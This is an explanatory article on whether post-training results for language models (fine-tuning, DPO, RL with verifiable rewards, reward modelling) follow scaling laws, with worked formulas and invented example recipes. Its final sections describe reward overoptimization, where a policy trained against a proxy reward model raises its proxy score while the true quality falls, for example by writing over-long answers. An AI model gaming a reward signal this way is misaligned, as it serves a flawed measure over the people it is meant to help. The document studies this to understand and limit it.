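# Whether post-training outcomes follow scaling laws

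## Post-training and what a scaling law claims

Developers train language models in two broad phases. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Post-training is all the training after that: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Pretraining error falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, data and compute, so they can use small runs to estimate how well a large one will do. Researchers disagree on whether post-training results follow equally useful curves or depend too much on the details of each run.

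### From base model to mathematics tutor

Suppose a developer wants a model that explains mathematics clearly and gets the answers right. The developer starts with a base model, which has been pretrained but not trained further. Given the question "What is 17 × 24?", a base model may continue with more exercise questions, because worksheets list one question after another. Supervised fine-tuning on worked answers teaches it to answer the question. From this stage on, RL researchers call the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and training changes that distribution.

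The next stage trains on preferences. The policy writes two explanations of the same problem, and an annotator, human or machine, marks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to give any response a score r. Researchers usually assume that P(first preferred) = 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), so a response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being preferred. The developer can then use RL to train the policy to get higher scores. The reward model only approximates what annotators want, so researchers distinguish the proxy reward, which training optimizes, from the gold reward, a more trusted score that they use to judge the result.

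Preference optimization does without the separate reward model and trains the policy on the pairs directly. Its best-known form, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes, for a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻,

−log σ( τ · [ log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ] )

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting policy, σ is the S-shaped function from the reward model's formula, and τ is a constant that controls how tightly π stays near π₀. The loss drops when the probability of the preferred explanation relative to the rejected one rises from its value under π₀.

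KL divergence measures how far training has moved the policy. It is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y sampled from the trained policy π, where π₀ is the starting policy. An unchanged policy has a KL divergence of zero. If its typical response has become ten times as likely as before, the value is about 2.3 nats (units of the natural logarithm). Many recipes subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy close to where it started.

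The last stage trains the policy on problems with known answers. A program compares the policy's final answer with the correct one and returns a reward of 1 or 0, so the method is called RL with verifiable rewards. Wolfe's *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* describes GRPO (group relative policy optimization) as the most common algorithm for this in published work on reasoning models. If the policy makes 16 attempts at a problem and 4 are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. Training, usually after rescaling these differences, makes the correct attempts more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every difference is zero and the problem contributes nothing to training.

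Developers report the outcome as pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct, or pass@N, the chance that at least one of N is. On a problem that the policy solves 20% of the time, pass@1 is 0.20 and pass@16 is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or 0.97. Policies with the same average pass@1 over a test set can differ in pass@N. A policy with a 50% chance of solving each problem and a policy that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but the first has a pass@16 close to 1 and the second has a pass@16 of 0.5.

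The order in this example is close to actual practice. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RL with verifiable rewards. For the family's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists about 2.3 million reasoning traces for supervised fine-tuning, 200,000 preference pairs for DPO and 105,000 prompts for RL, which used no KL penalty. The data mixture consists of the prompts, tasks and preference pairs, and their proportions. The recipe is everything else the developer chooses, apart from the base model: algorithm, loss, hyperparameters, numerical precision and infrastructure.

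### The pretraining law

The standard of comparison is *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan and colleagues. They found that test loss (the average penalty for assigning low probability to the token that came next) falls as a power of model size, dataset size and compute. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the exponents as −0.076 for parameters, −0.095 for data and −0.050 for compute, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. The result drew attention because the same power laws held over many orders of magnitude.

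Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, the unpredictability of text itself, which no amount of scale removes. The term a/N^α is the cost of having a finite model, and b/D^β the cost of stopping after finitely many steps on a finite sample.

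The constants that the paper printed were slightly off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and refitted the formula. They traced the error to an optimizer that had stopped too early and to rounding, and arrived at E = 1.8172, a = 482.01, α = 0.3478, b = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. Take N = 70 billion and D = 1.4 trillion, the size and data of Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their advice:

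- a/N^α = 482.01 / 5,915 ≈ 0.081
- b/D^β = 2085.43 / 27,740 ≈ 0.075
- L ≈ 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.97 nats per token

A loss of 1.97 means that the model assigns the actual next token a probability of about 14% (a geometric average); at the floor E, it would be about 16%. Doubling both N and D, which quadruples the compute, lowers the predicted loss only to 1.94. The unrounded 2022 constants predict 1.92 for Chinchilla itself. The gap of 0.05 between the two fits is about a third of the 0.16 that scale could still remove.

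A developer can also use the formula to divide a compute budget between parameters and data. Training compute is roughly 6ND, and for a fixed budget the loss is lowest where α·a/N^α equals β·b/D^β. For Chinchilla, the corrected constants give 0.028 on both sides, so its 20 tokens per parameter is close to the best split. The 2022 constants give 0.029 and 0.041, so the best split would use much more data per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues put the implied ratio at about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicts with the results of the 2022 paper's two other estimation methods.

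The 2020 and 2022 papers disagreed about how to divide compute between model size and data. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues advised a model 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times the data, while Hoffmann and colleagues advised increasing both equally. Chinchilla, built on the later advice, beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same training compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reviews one study that resolved the discrepancy by accounting for the last layer's compute, the length of the learning-rate warmup and optimizer tuning at each scale, and another that attributed much of it to leaving embedding parameters out of the count. The law's practical advice therefore depended on how researchers trained their models and counted parameters and compute.

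### Four claims under one name

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* defines a scaling law as an extrapolation to a target model from models with fewer parameters or smaller training sets, which typically share an architecture and a training distribution. Papers on post-training use the term more loosely. Suppose the developer of the mathematics tutor records pass@1 throughout the RL stage and announces that it follows a law. That could mean any of these:

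1. A curve fits the points observed so far.
2. A curve fitted to the early part of the run forecasts the rest of the same run (a within-run forecast).
3. Curves fitted to small models forecast the result for a larger one (an across-size forecast).
4. The same constants hold under another recipe, base model or dataset.

Each claim is stronger than the one before, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

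A curve can fit existing results closely and still leave the forecast at larger compute very uncertain. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found two curves of the form above that fitted a synthetic set of pretraining results with errors within 1% of the best possible. When extended to 300 times the compute, the curves differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. On four real sets of runs, curves that fitted at least as well as the one returned by the standard procedure disagreed by factors of 14 to 146.

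A within-run forecast can be tested, but the test is easy in one respect because only the amount of training changes between the early and late parts of the run. The best-known forecasts of this type are in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which specifies "fixed model and training data" beside its formula. If the developer's curve at 8,000 GPU-hours correctly predicts pass@1 at 16,000, it helps the developer decide whether to continue. The curve doesn't provide an estimate for a model ten times larger, whose own curve may start higher, climb at a different rate and level off at a different point.

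Pretraining has passed the across-size test at least once, under demanding conditions. The model card for Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, part of an open suite of models made for studying scaling, reports a forecast registered before the run. Based on small runs, it predicted the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model, at about 300 times the compute, to within 0.2%. The forecasting method mattered a good deal. *Meta Models* (2026) re-examined the suite's seven held-out runs and found that the team's own forecast had an average error of 0.018 nats, compared with 0.149 for a plain fit of the Hoffmann formula to the smaller runs. All the runs shared one recipe, so the success is evidence for the third claim but not the fourth.

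Even pretraining has a mixed record on the fourth claim. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on two other datasets. The exponent for how model size should grow with compute was 0.50 on web text and 0.53 on computer code, close to the original. This result is about how to split a compute budget, and it does not show that the loss itself, or the floor E, is the same for code as for prose. *ArchSpace* (2026) applied a pretraining law, without refitting it, to runs with more tokens per parameter and a different warmup than the runs used to fit it. The law overpredicted every loss, by about 1% on average. That is a good forecast, but the final losses of all the recipes in that comparison were also within 1% of the lowest, so the error was about as large as the differences a developer would want to detect.

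Developers often don't need transferable constants. If they use small runs to choose between two recipes, they only need the better one to stay better at full size. This approach would fail if there were a ranking reversal, meaning the recipe that did better in small runs did worse at full size.

### What changes after pretraining

Three features of post-training make the pretraining law a poor template from the outset.

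Post-training outcomes are often bounded scores. If pass@1 rises from 0.4 to 0.5 to 0.6 with successive tenfold increases in compute, a straight line through those points reaches 1.0 after four more increases and an impossible 1.1 after the fifth. Any usable curve therefore has to bend towards a ceiling, written A, which is the performance it approaches as compute grows without limit. Khatri and colleagues use a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, partly for this reason. The ceiling is one more constant to estimate, and early measurements constrain it weakly. Scores can also stay flat while a model improves. In the Marin suite, benchmark accuracy stayed near chance below about 10²¹ floating-point operations while the underlying probabilities improved smoothly, so the team fitted its law to the probabilities and then converted them to accuracy.

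The choice of score can decide whether there is a trend to extrapolate. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents in two video-game environments and could not extrapolate average reward reliably. When they instead ranked the agents against each other with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, the ratings could be extrapolated over up to two orders of magnitude in compute. Their agents were small networks without any language pretraining, so the lesson for language models is about how to measure performance. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found a related problem in language models they trained on chess. Pass@1 kept rising during RL, while pass@16 in the larger models stayed nearly flat, so whether more RL compute helped those models depended on how many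 attempts the score allowed.

RL also generates its own training data. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes RL with verifiable rewards as two separate computing workloads, a generator that writes responses and a trainer that updates the policy on them. Each update changes the next batch of responses, whereas pretraining text stays the same whatever the model does, so a small early difference between two RL recipes can change what each policy trains on later. The symbol D, the amount of training data, also has no obvious counterpart in RL, because one could count problems, responses or tokens, and these do not grow in proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues expected their results to carry over between datasets only as long as a model does not go through the data more than once, but Khatri and colleagues scaled compute by passing repeatedly over some 53,000 mathematics problems, with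 new responses each time.

Post-training starts from a model that already has abilities. Shen and colleagues note that RL on a randomly initialized language model is not yet practical, because such a model almost never earns a reward. GRPO gets no signal from a problem when all sixteen sampled answers fail. The problems the policy can learn from at the start therefore depend on pretraining and the supervised stage, and neither N nor the amount of RL compute measures this. Two base models with 7 billion parameters each sit at the same point on the horizontal axis of a size curve, even if one was trained on far more mathematics.

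## The argument that no scaling law should be expected

The case against post-training laws begins with everything that model size and compute leave out. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. Post-training outcomes depend strongly on the recipe, the base model and the data mixture.
2. Small experiments differ from frontier runs in all three.
3. A curve fitted to scale alone takes no account of these differences.
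4. So the curve will not carry over from small experiments to a frontier run.

Hardly anyone disputes that post-training outcomes depend on the training recipe and the model. Khatri and colleagues call the scaling of RL "more art than science" and found that different recipes plateau at different levels of performance. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, reports that the ranking of algorithms changed with model size. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, gave a Qwen model and a Gemma model the same mathematics training, and on many tasks outside mathematics one model improved while the other got worse.

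It is harder to check how far small experiments differ from frontier runs, because frontier developers publish little about their recipes. In *How to scale RL* (2025), an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, the researcher Nathan Lambert calls the set of tricks that works on a given model and dataset a well-kept secret. He also notes that the study by Khatri and colleagues gives no information on the effect of different data or how to choose a base model.

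Sceptics in print usually make a narrower claim than the full conclusion. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), contrasts pretraining, which he calls almost as predictable as a physical law, with RL with verifiable rewards, for which he sees "no well fit publicly known trend". Khatri and colleagues had published their fits two months earlier, but each fit covered one model and dataset, whereas Patel objects to projections of progress across generations of models. He also cites Toby Ord's estimate that RL compute would have to grow about a million-fold to give a boost similar to one GPT generation. That estimate is itself an extrapolation, and it gives a reason to expect poor returns from RL compute but not to think the returns are impossible to forecast.

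O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) come closer to the argument above in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, where they write, "Post-training has no single such law because it has several axes at once". The axes are base model size, the amount of supervised data, the number of parameters that fine-tuning updates, and whether data is counted in examples or tokens. They fit a separate curve along some of these axes, so they object to a single law for all of post-training.

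### Pretraining laws are conditional too

Pretraining scaling laws also depend on the setup, so such dependence is not enough to rule out a law. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) compares models pretrained on different mixtures by their loss on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The exponent on data is 0.45 when the mixture includes code and 0.18 when it does not. Ten times as much data therefore shrinks the part of the loss that more data can remove by a factor of 2.8 with code in the mixture and 1.5 without it. The mixture affects both the level of the loss and how fast it falls, but each mixture still follows its own curve, and the mixtures with code and mathematics outperform those without at every model size.

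Task scores depend on the data mixture in the same way. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), a model trained only on C4, a collection of web text, kept improving with scale on general questions but fell back towards chance on code and mathematics. The paper describes its laws as conditional on the data mixture and filtering, and says the exponents may depend on the training recipe.

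Pretraining forecasts succeed despite all this because the forecaster keeps the setup the same, or adjusts it by a known rule, between the small runs and the large one. Dependence on a detail of the setup spoils a forecast only when that detail changes between the small runs and the large one in a way the forecaster has not allowed for.

The sceptic can reply that post-training makes this much harder. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about learning from small pretraining runs, but only for research that improves the model while holding the data fixed. Their method relies on an earlier finding that models with the same pretraining loss have the same capabilities, even across architectures, as long as they share the same pretraining data. When the data changes, loss is no longer a reliable proxy for capability. Their optimism therefore doesn't extend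 to a developer who revises the problem set between a trial and the final run.

### How the constants can behave

It helps to write the outcome as

R = f(C; θ)

where C is the compute spent on post-training and θ is the list of constants that the recipe, the base model and the data mixture set between them. For an S-shaped curve, θ contains the starting score, the ceiling, the steepness and the compute at which half of the gain has arrived. Fitting a law means estimating θ from small runs. The sceptic is right that θ varies from one setup to another, but a forecast depends on how it behaves as scale grows, and there are three possibilities:

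- Fixed constants: θ differs between recipes, but for any one recipe it is the same at small and large scale. The developer estimates it for each candidate and extrapolates each curve separately.
- Predictable drift: θ changes with scale according to a rule. The developer needs more small runs, enough to fit the rule as well as the curve.
- Unpredictable change: θ, or the form of f itself, changes with scale in a way that small runs do not reveal.

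Change prevents prediction only if the change is itself unpredictable. A forecast within a single run requires θ to stay constant during that run, while a forecast across model sizes requires θ to stay constant, or to change predictably, from one base model to the next.

Supervised fine-tuning provides an example of fixed constants. O'Neill and colleagues tripled the number of fresh training examples, from 5,000 to 15,000, for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Validation loss fell by about 20% at all three sizes on one customer's dataset, and by about 8% on another's. A developer could use the improvement measured on the smallest model to predict the improvement on the largest, but not to predict the improvement on the other dataset. This test provides no evidence about RL, and it was a favourable one because the outcome was a loss much like the pretraining loss, the recipe was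 frozen, and the largest model was only 3.5 times the size of the smallest.

*Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025), from Sorbonne University and Apple, shows how a developer can handle drift in pretraining by adding the share of each data source to the formula as an input. A few small runs are enough to estimate the constants, and the formula then predicts the loss for larger models and for proportions that none of those runs used. The closest result in RL comes from Shen and colleagues, who studied language models trained on chess. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after a given amount of RL, and the relationship became more regular as RL compute grew. The base model therefore changes the RL curve, but in those experiments pretraining loss, which is known before RL begins, accounted for much of the change.

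### Two exact laws that cross

Fixed constants make forecasting possible, but they do not make a small comparison safe. Take two invented recipes for the mathematics tutor, with C in thousands of GPU-hours and the outcome as the gain in pass@1 over the starting policy:

- Recipe X gains 0.27/(1 + 1/C)
- Recipe Y gains 0.36/(1 + 3/C)

The number on top is the most each recipe can gain. The number divided by C is the compute at which the recipe reaches half of that gain, which is 1,000 GPU-hours for X and 3,000 for Y. X improves faster at first but levels off sooner and at a lower gain than Y.

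| GPU-hours | Gain from X | Gain from Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.135 | 0.090 |
| 2,000 | 0.180 | 0.144 |
| 5,000 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| 16,000 | 0.254 | 0.303 |

A developer who compares the two at 1,000 GPU-hours chooses X, and at 16,000 ends up almost five points worse off. The ranking reverses even though both recipes follow exact laws with fixed constants, so a reversal is not evidence that no law exists. Khatri and colleagues found similar reversals among real methods, some of which looked better at small compute but fell behind when extrapolated to large compute.

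In principle, the developer can avoid the mistake by measuring each recipe once more, even below the crossing. For curves of this form, 1/gain plotted against 1/C is a straight line, so two points determine it. Y's gains at 1,000 and 2,000 GPU-hours have reciprocals of 11.11 and 6.94. The line through these points reaches 2.78 at 1/C = 0, which gives the correct limit of 1/2.78, or 0.36.

That calculation needs very precise data. Suppose the second measurement of Y comes out one point low, at 0.134 instead of 0.144. The estimated limit falls from 0.36 to 0.26, the forecast for 16,000 GPU-hours falls from 0.303 to 0.234, and Y appears never to catch up with X. An error of one point is ordinary, because with a single answer to each of 1,000 problems and a pass@1 near 0.5, sampling alone produces a standard error of up to 1.6 points. The developer needs either repeated measurements or runs long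 enough for the curves to start bending.

Lourie and colleagues had the same problem in pretraining when they compared two places to put the normalization layers in a transformer. When they let each design have its own loss floor, the fitted curves crossed beyond the sizes they had tested, but when they assumed a common floor, the design that led in their experiments stayed ahead. The predicted crossing depended on an estimate of the floor, which they found varied wildly between samples of runs.

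### Apparent and real unpredictability

Someone with good data on recipe X can also mispredict its gains by fitting the wrong formula. The recipe gains 0.090, 0.135 and 0.180 at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 GPU-hours, which is 0.045 for each doubling, so a straight line on a logarithmic axis fits all three points exactly. That line reaches X's limit of 0.27 at 8,000 GPU-hours and rises to 0.315 at 16,000, where the true gain is 0.254.

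Cheng and colleagues found this ambiguity when training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained one copy on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems, then fitted both a straight line and an S-shaped curve to the first 200 steps. Both fits had an average R² above 0.99, meaning they accounted for over 99% of the variation in the scores. They then continued training to step 350, bringing the total compute to nearly twice that of the first 200 steps. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run with added code flattened and followed the S-shaped curve better.

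This could be the unpredictable change that the sceptic needs, if a modest change in the data mixture altered the form of f. It could also be one form with different constants, because an S-shaped curve is nearly straight around its midpoint and the mathematics run may not have reached the bend. Cheng and colleagues' own theory fits the second reading, because they derive both formulas as approximations to the same training process over a limited range of compute, though for a simplified model with a single training prompt. One run per mixture and a doubling of compute are not enough to show which reading is right. Someone forecasting at step 200 would have had the same problem either way, but a longer trial run would solve it if the second reading is right.

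Poor tuning can also hide a scaling law that exists. Lourie and colleagues fitted pretraining laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters while varying how many hyperparameter configurations they tried at each size. With 4 configurations, no law was visible. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated weakly, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models were much more sensitive to their hyperparameters than larger ones, so a careless search added the most noise to the runs that the fit relied on.

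Scattered results from small post-training runs may have the same cause, but checking would take a lot of compute. In the RL study by Khatri and colleagues, the runs that compared design choices used up to 16,000 GPU-hours each. A search over 256 configurations at that length would take about 4.1 million GPU-hours, roughly ten times the compute of their whole study. The pattern of sensitivity may also differ after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, O'Neill and colleagues found that the highest learning rate they tried destabilized the larger models first.

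These explanations don't account for all the irregularity, at least for task scores. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on whether pretraining loss predicts performance on particular tasks. After a suitable transformation, a linear law fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setting could change the trend completely. This is better evidence for the sceptic than variation in θ, however large, because developers judge post-training mainly by task scores, and here the form of the relationship changed for reasons that nobody had identified in advance.

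Outcomes can still be predictable without a simple formula. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, agree that no simple family of curves covers how task scores change during pretraining. They trained a small neural network on the histories of 144 pretraining runs and gave it the first fifth of new runs. Its forecasts of accuracy on 66 tasks were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for the standard S-shaped formula, even though the formula was given the future loss. The network correctly predicted which of two training configurations would end up better 77% of the time. In the notation above, f had no simple form but was regular enough to learn from examples. The approach needs a large library of finished runs, and applying it to RL would require assembling one from RL runs.

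### What each side must show

The sceptic has to show that a scaling law's constants change with scale in a way that small experiments could not have revealed. Results that differ between recipes, base models or datasets don't show this, and neither does a ranking reversal. The small runs must also be well tuned and long enough to show any bend in the curve, because otherwise the prediction may fail because of how the experiment was run.

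Anyone defending a scaling law has to forecast results that were not used to fit it. Zheng and colleagues argue that predictive power is a scaling law's most important feature, and that earlier studies of RL scaling mostly failed to test it. The test must also include the change the developer intends to make, because a correct forecast within one run doesn't show what will happen when the base model, recipe or data mixture changes.

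## Reward models and optimization against them

Reward modelling resembles pretraining more than RL does, because the data is fixed and training minimizes one loss, the average of −log P(preferred response wins). A model that has learned nothing gives each response a one-half probability of winning, so its loss is 0.69. A developer could use a scaling law for this loss to predict how much a larger reward model or more comparisons would help. Predicting what happens to a policy that trains against the reward model's scores requires separate laws.

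### Reward-model loss and scale

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used votes from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, because paid annotation is too expensive for experiments across a wide range of dataset sizes. The researchers paired two answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. They trained reward models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, all from the Qwen2.5 family, on about 15 million such pairs. Each run used every pair once, with the same learning rate and batch size at every model size. They then tracked the loss on test comparisons from other sources and found three patterns.

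On all three adversarial test sets, the loss fell as a power law in the amount of training data at every model size. In these tests, the rejected response either has a hidden flaw, such as an inserted factual error, or reads well but wanders off topic.

On objective tests, where one response is correct and the other is wrong, only the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six test sets with more training data. The 1.5-billion model improved on none. The 7-billion model improved slightly on a programming test and an instruction-following test, but its loss rose on harder tests, including the graduate-level science questions of GPQA. Extrapolating the two smaller models' GPQA curves would have wrongly predicted that more data makes the largest model worse at judging science answers.

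Subjective tests showed no scaling trend. They used votes from Chatbot Arena users, ratings from trained annotators and judgements from GPT-4. Loss on these tests soon levelled off or even rose as training data increased, and the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter models performed similarly.

Wang and colleagues suspect that style explains part of the third pattern. Early in training, the reward model chose correctly in 82% of pairs where the preferred answer was longer, but in only 57% where it was shorter. More data raised accuracy on the pairs with shorter preferred answers and left it about the same on the others, so the model came to rely less on length. Arena users and GPT-4 do reward length and formatting to some extent, so a reward model that stops doing so can agree with them less even as it gets better at judging content. After a statistical correction for style, the 72-billion-parameter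 model beat the 7-billion one on two of the three subjective test sets. More training data still didn't help, and they don't explain why.

In a second experiment, reward models picked the best of 256 responses and an AI judge rated the picks. On the Alpaca Eval benchmark, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after 0.6 million training pairs. On Arena Hard, whose instructions to the judge ask for concise answers, performance kept improving until 10 million pairs. A developer could therefore conclude from the same reward models that more data stops helping early or much later, depending on how the responses are judged.

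Two further results count against easy extrapolation. The training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model dropped suddenly at about 12.6 million pairs, as the gradients briefly spiked. A smooth curve fitted to the first 12 million pairs would not have predicted the drop. On one test of harmlessness, the loss fell with training for the smallest model, levelled off for the middle one and rose for the largest. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to growing caution about requests that only sound harmful. The adversarial results are good evidence that a power law fits across a wide range of model sizes, but the other tests show that the direction of a trend can change with size.

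Among finished reward models from different developers, scores are even less related to size. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) averages the scores of published models over three benchmarks. Among scalar reward models, which output a single number, two with 8 billion parameters scored 74.2 and 77.5, while a 20-billion model scored 73.6 and a 27-billion model scored 73.8. The 7-billion version of the 20-billion model scored 73.9. One 70-billion model came last at 66.5 and another came first at 78.8. These models also differ in data, recipe and base model, so the comparison shows that parameter count is a poor guide to scores when those factors vary, but it can't refute a scaling law that holds them fixed.

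Chen and colleagues also trained their own reward models, which write out a reasoned judgement before choosing a response. The series that started from ordinary instruction-tuned models scored 73.9, 77.8 and 81.2 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. These scores are close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of model size, but any two points fit a line exactly, so only the third tests the fit. The other series started from models that had already learned from 800,000 reasoning examples. It scored 69.2, 79.6 and 81.5, which is far from a straight line. A developer who compared the starting points only at 7 billion parameters would prefer the instruction-tuned model, which leads by almost five points at that size but is 1.8 points behind at 14 billion and about level at 32 billion.

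### How optimization against a proxy goes wrong

The easiest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which involves no further training. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger n means stronger selection. If the mathematics tutor writes 16 explanations and shows the student the highest-scoring one, that explanation will be better on average than a single attempt, provided that the reward model tends to score good explanations above bad ones.

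The reward model's scores contain errors, though, and selection favours responses whose scores are too high. Suppose the proxy reward is the sum of the gold reward and independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has half the variance of the gold reward. On average, two thirds of any gain in proxy reward is then a gain in gold reward, and the rest is noise. The gold reward therefore rises less than the proxy reward, but it continues to rise.

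The gold reward falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as selection gets stronger. For example, longer explanations may have been better in the comparisons that trained the reward model, up to the longest that annotators saw. Stronger selection then yields explanations far longer than those, which the reward model scores highly but students find useless. The proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

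*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example from one prompt, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, the top answer was about a tornado, and it had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, the top answer was about a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Results for single prompts are this erratic, and the regularity that the paper reports appears only in averages over many prompts.

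### The 2022 laws

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human annotators to measure the gold reward, because human annotation would have required a very large number of labels. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or RL without a KL penalty. All the models belonged to the GPT-3 family.

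They measured the amount of optimization by d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, they calculated it with the formula KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, so n = 16 gives 1.8 nats and n = 1,000 gives 5.9. In RL the divergence grows as training proceeds. They set the gold reward of the starting policy to zero and scaled it so that one unit is a standard deviation. It followed

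- R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- R(d) = d(α − β log d) for RL

Broadly, the constant α is the rate at which optimization improves the response at first, and β is the rate at which the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to responses unlike those the reward model trained on. Both constants are unrelated to the exponents of the pretraining law.

Both constants of the best-of-n law changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its parameter count, and β fell as the reward model grew. In RL, the same α fit every size, and only β fell. Gao and colleagues left out two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters, which performed near chance and did not follow the trend.

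The best-of-n law also passed a test on new data. Gao and colleagues chose its form when they had seen data only up to n = 1,000, then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, and the law predicted the results accurately. This extended the KL divergence from about 6 to 10 nats, a 30% increase in d. They also fitted the RL law to the early part of its curves and extrapolated it to larger divergences, but they had chosen that form from several by comparing how well each extrapolated. Both tests extrapolate to more optimization, not to larger reward models, so they are more like forecasts within a run than forecasts across model sizes.

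Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. A linear function of d looked about right but predicted poorly. This is awkward for developers, who watch the proxy reward throughout training and rarely have a gold reward to compare it with.

Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a better position and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Like early stopping, a KL penalty made the gold reward stop changing sooner but did not raise its peak. The researchers mostly used default settings for their RL runs, and they warn that the penalty result could be sensitive to hyperparameters and that other settings might produce different trends.

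### Where the gold reward peaks

Setting the derivative of each law to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n sampling, R = αd − βd², so the derivative, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β). The gold reward there is α²/(4β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance.

For RL, R = αd − βd log d, and its derivative is α − β log d − β. The derivative is zero at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the reward peaks at βd. The gain falls back to zero at e ≈ 2.7 times that distance.

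Take invented constants that match the qualitative findings, α = 1.0 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for RL:

| d | KL (nats) | Best-of-n gold reward | RL gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| 5.0 | 25 | 0.00 | 1.39 |
| 7.4 | 54.6 | – | 1.48 |
| 20.1 | 403 | – | 0.00 |

Best-of-n sampling peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to about 1,400 responses per prompt. Losing the whole gain would require about 200 billion responses per prompt, so the table omits values beyond that. RL peaks at d = e² ≈ 7.4, much further from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that RL needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold reward and to damage it. They therefore advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

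The position of the RL peak depends exponentially on α/β, which makes it hard to forecast. Suppose the developer estimates β as 0.18 when the true value is 0.20, an error of 10%. The predicted peak moves from 55 nats to 106, and the predicted reward at the peak from 1.48 to 1.86. If the developer trains to 106 nats, the actual gold reward is 1.38, so the forecast is 35% too high. But stopping there gives up only 0.10 of reward compared with the true peak, because the curve is flat near its top. The same error in β for best-of-n sampling would raise the predicted peak by only 11%. A developer can use a law like this to decide roughly when to stop, even if the estimate of the final reward is poor.

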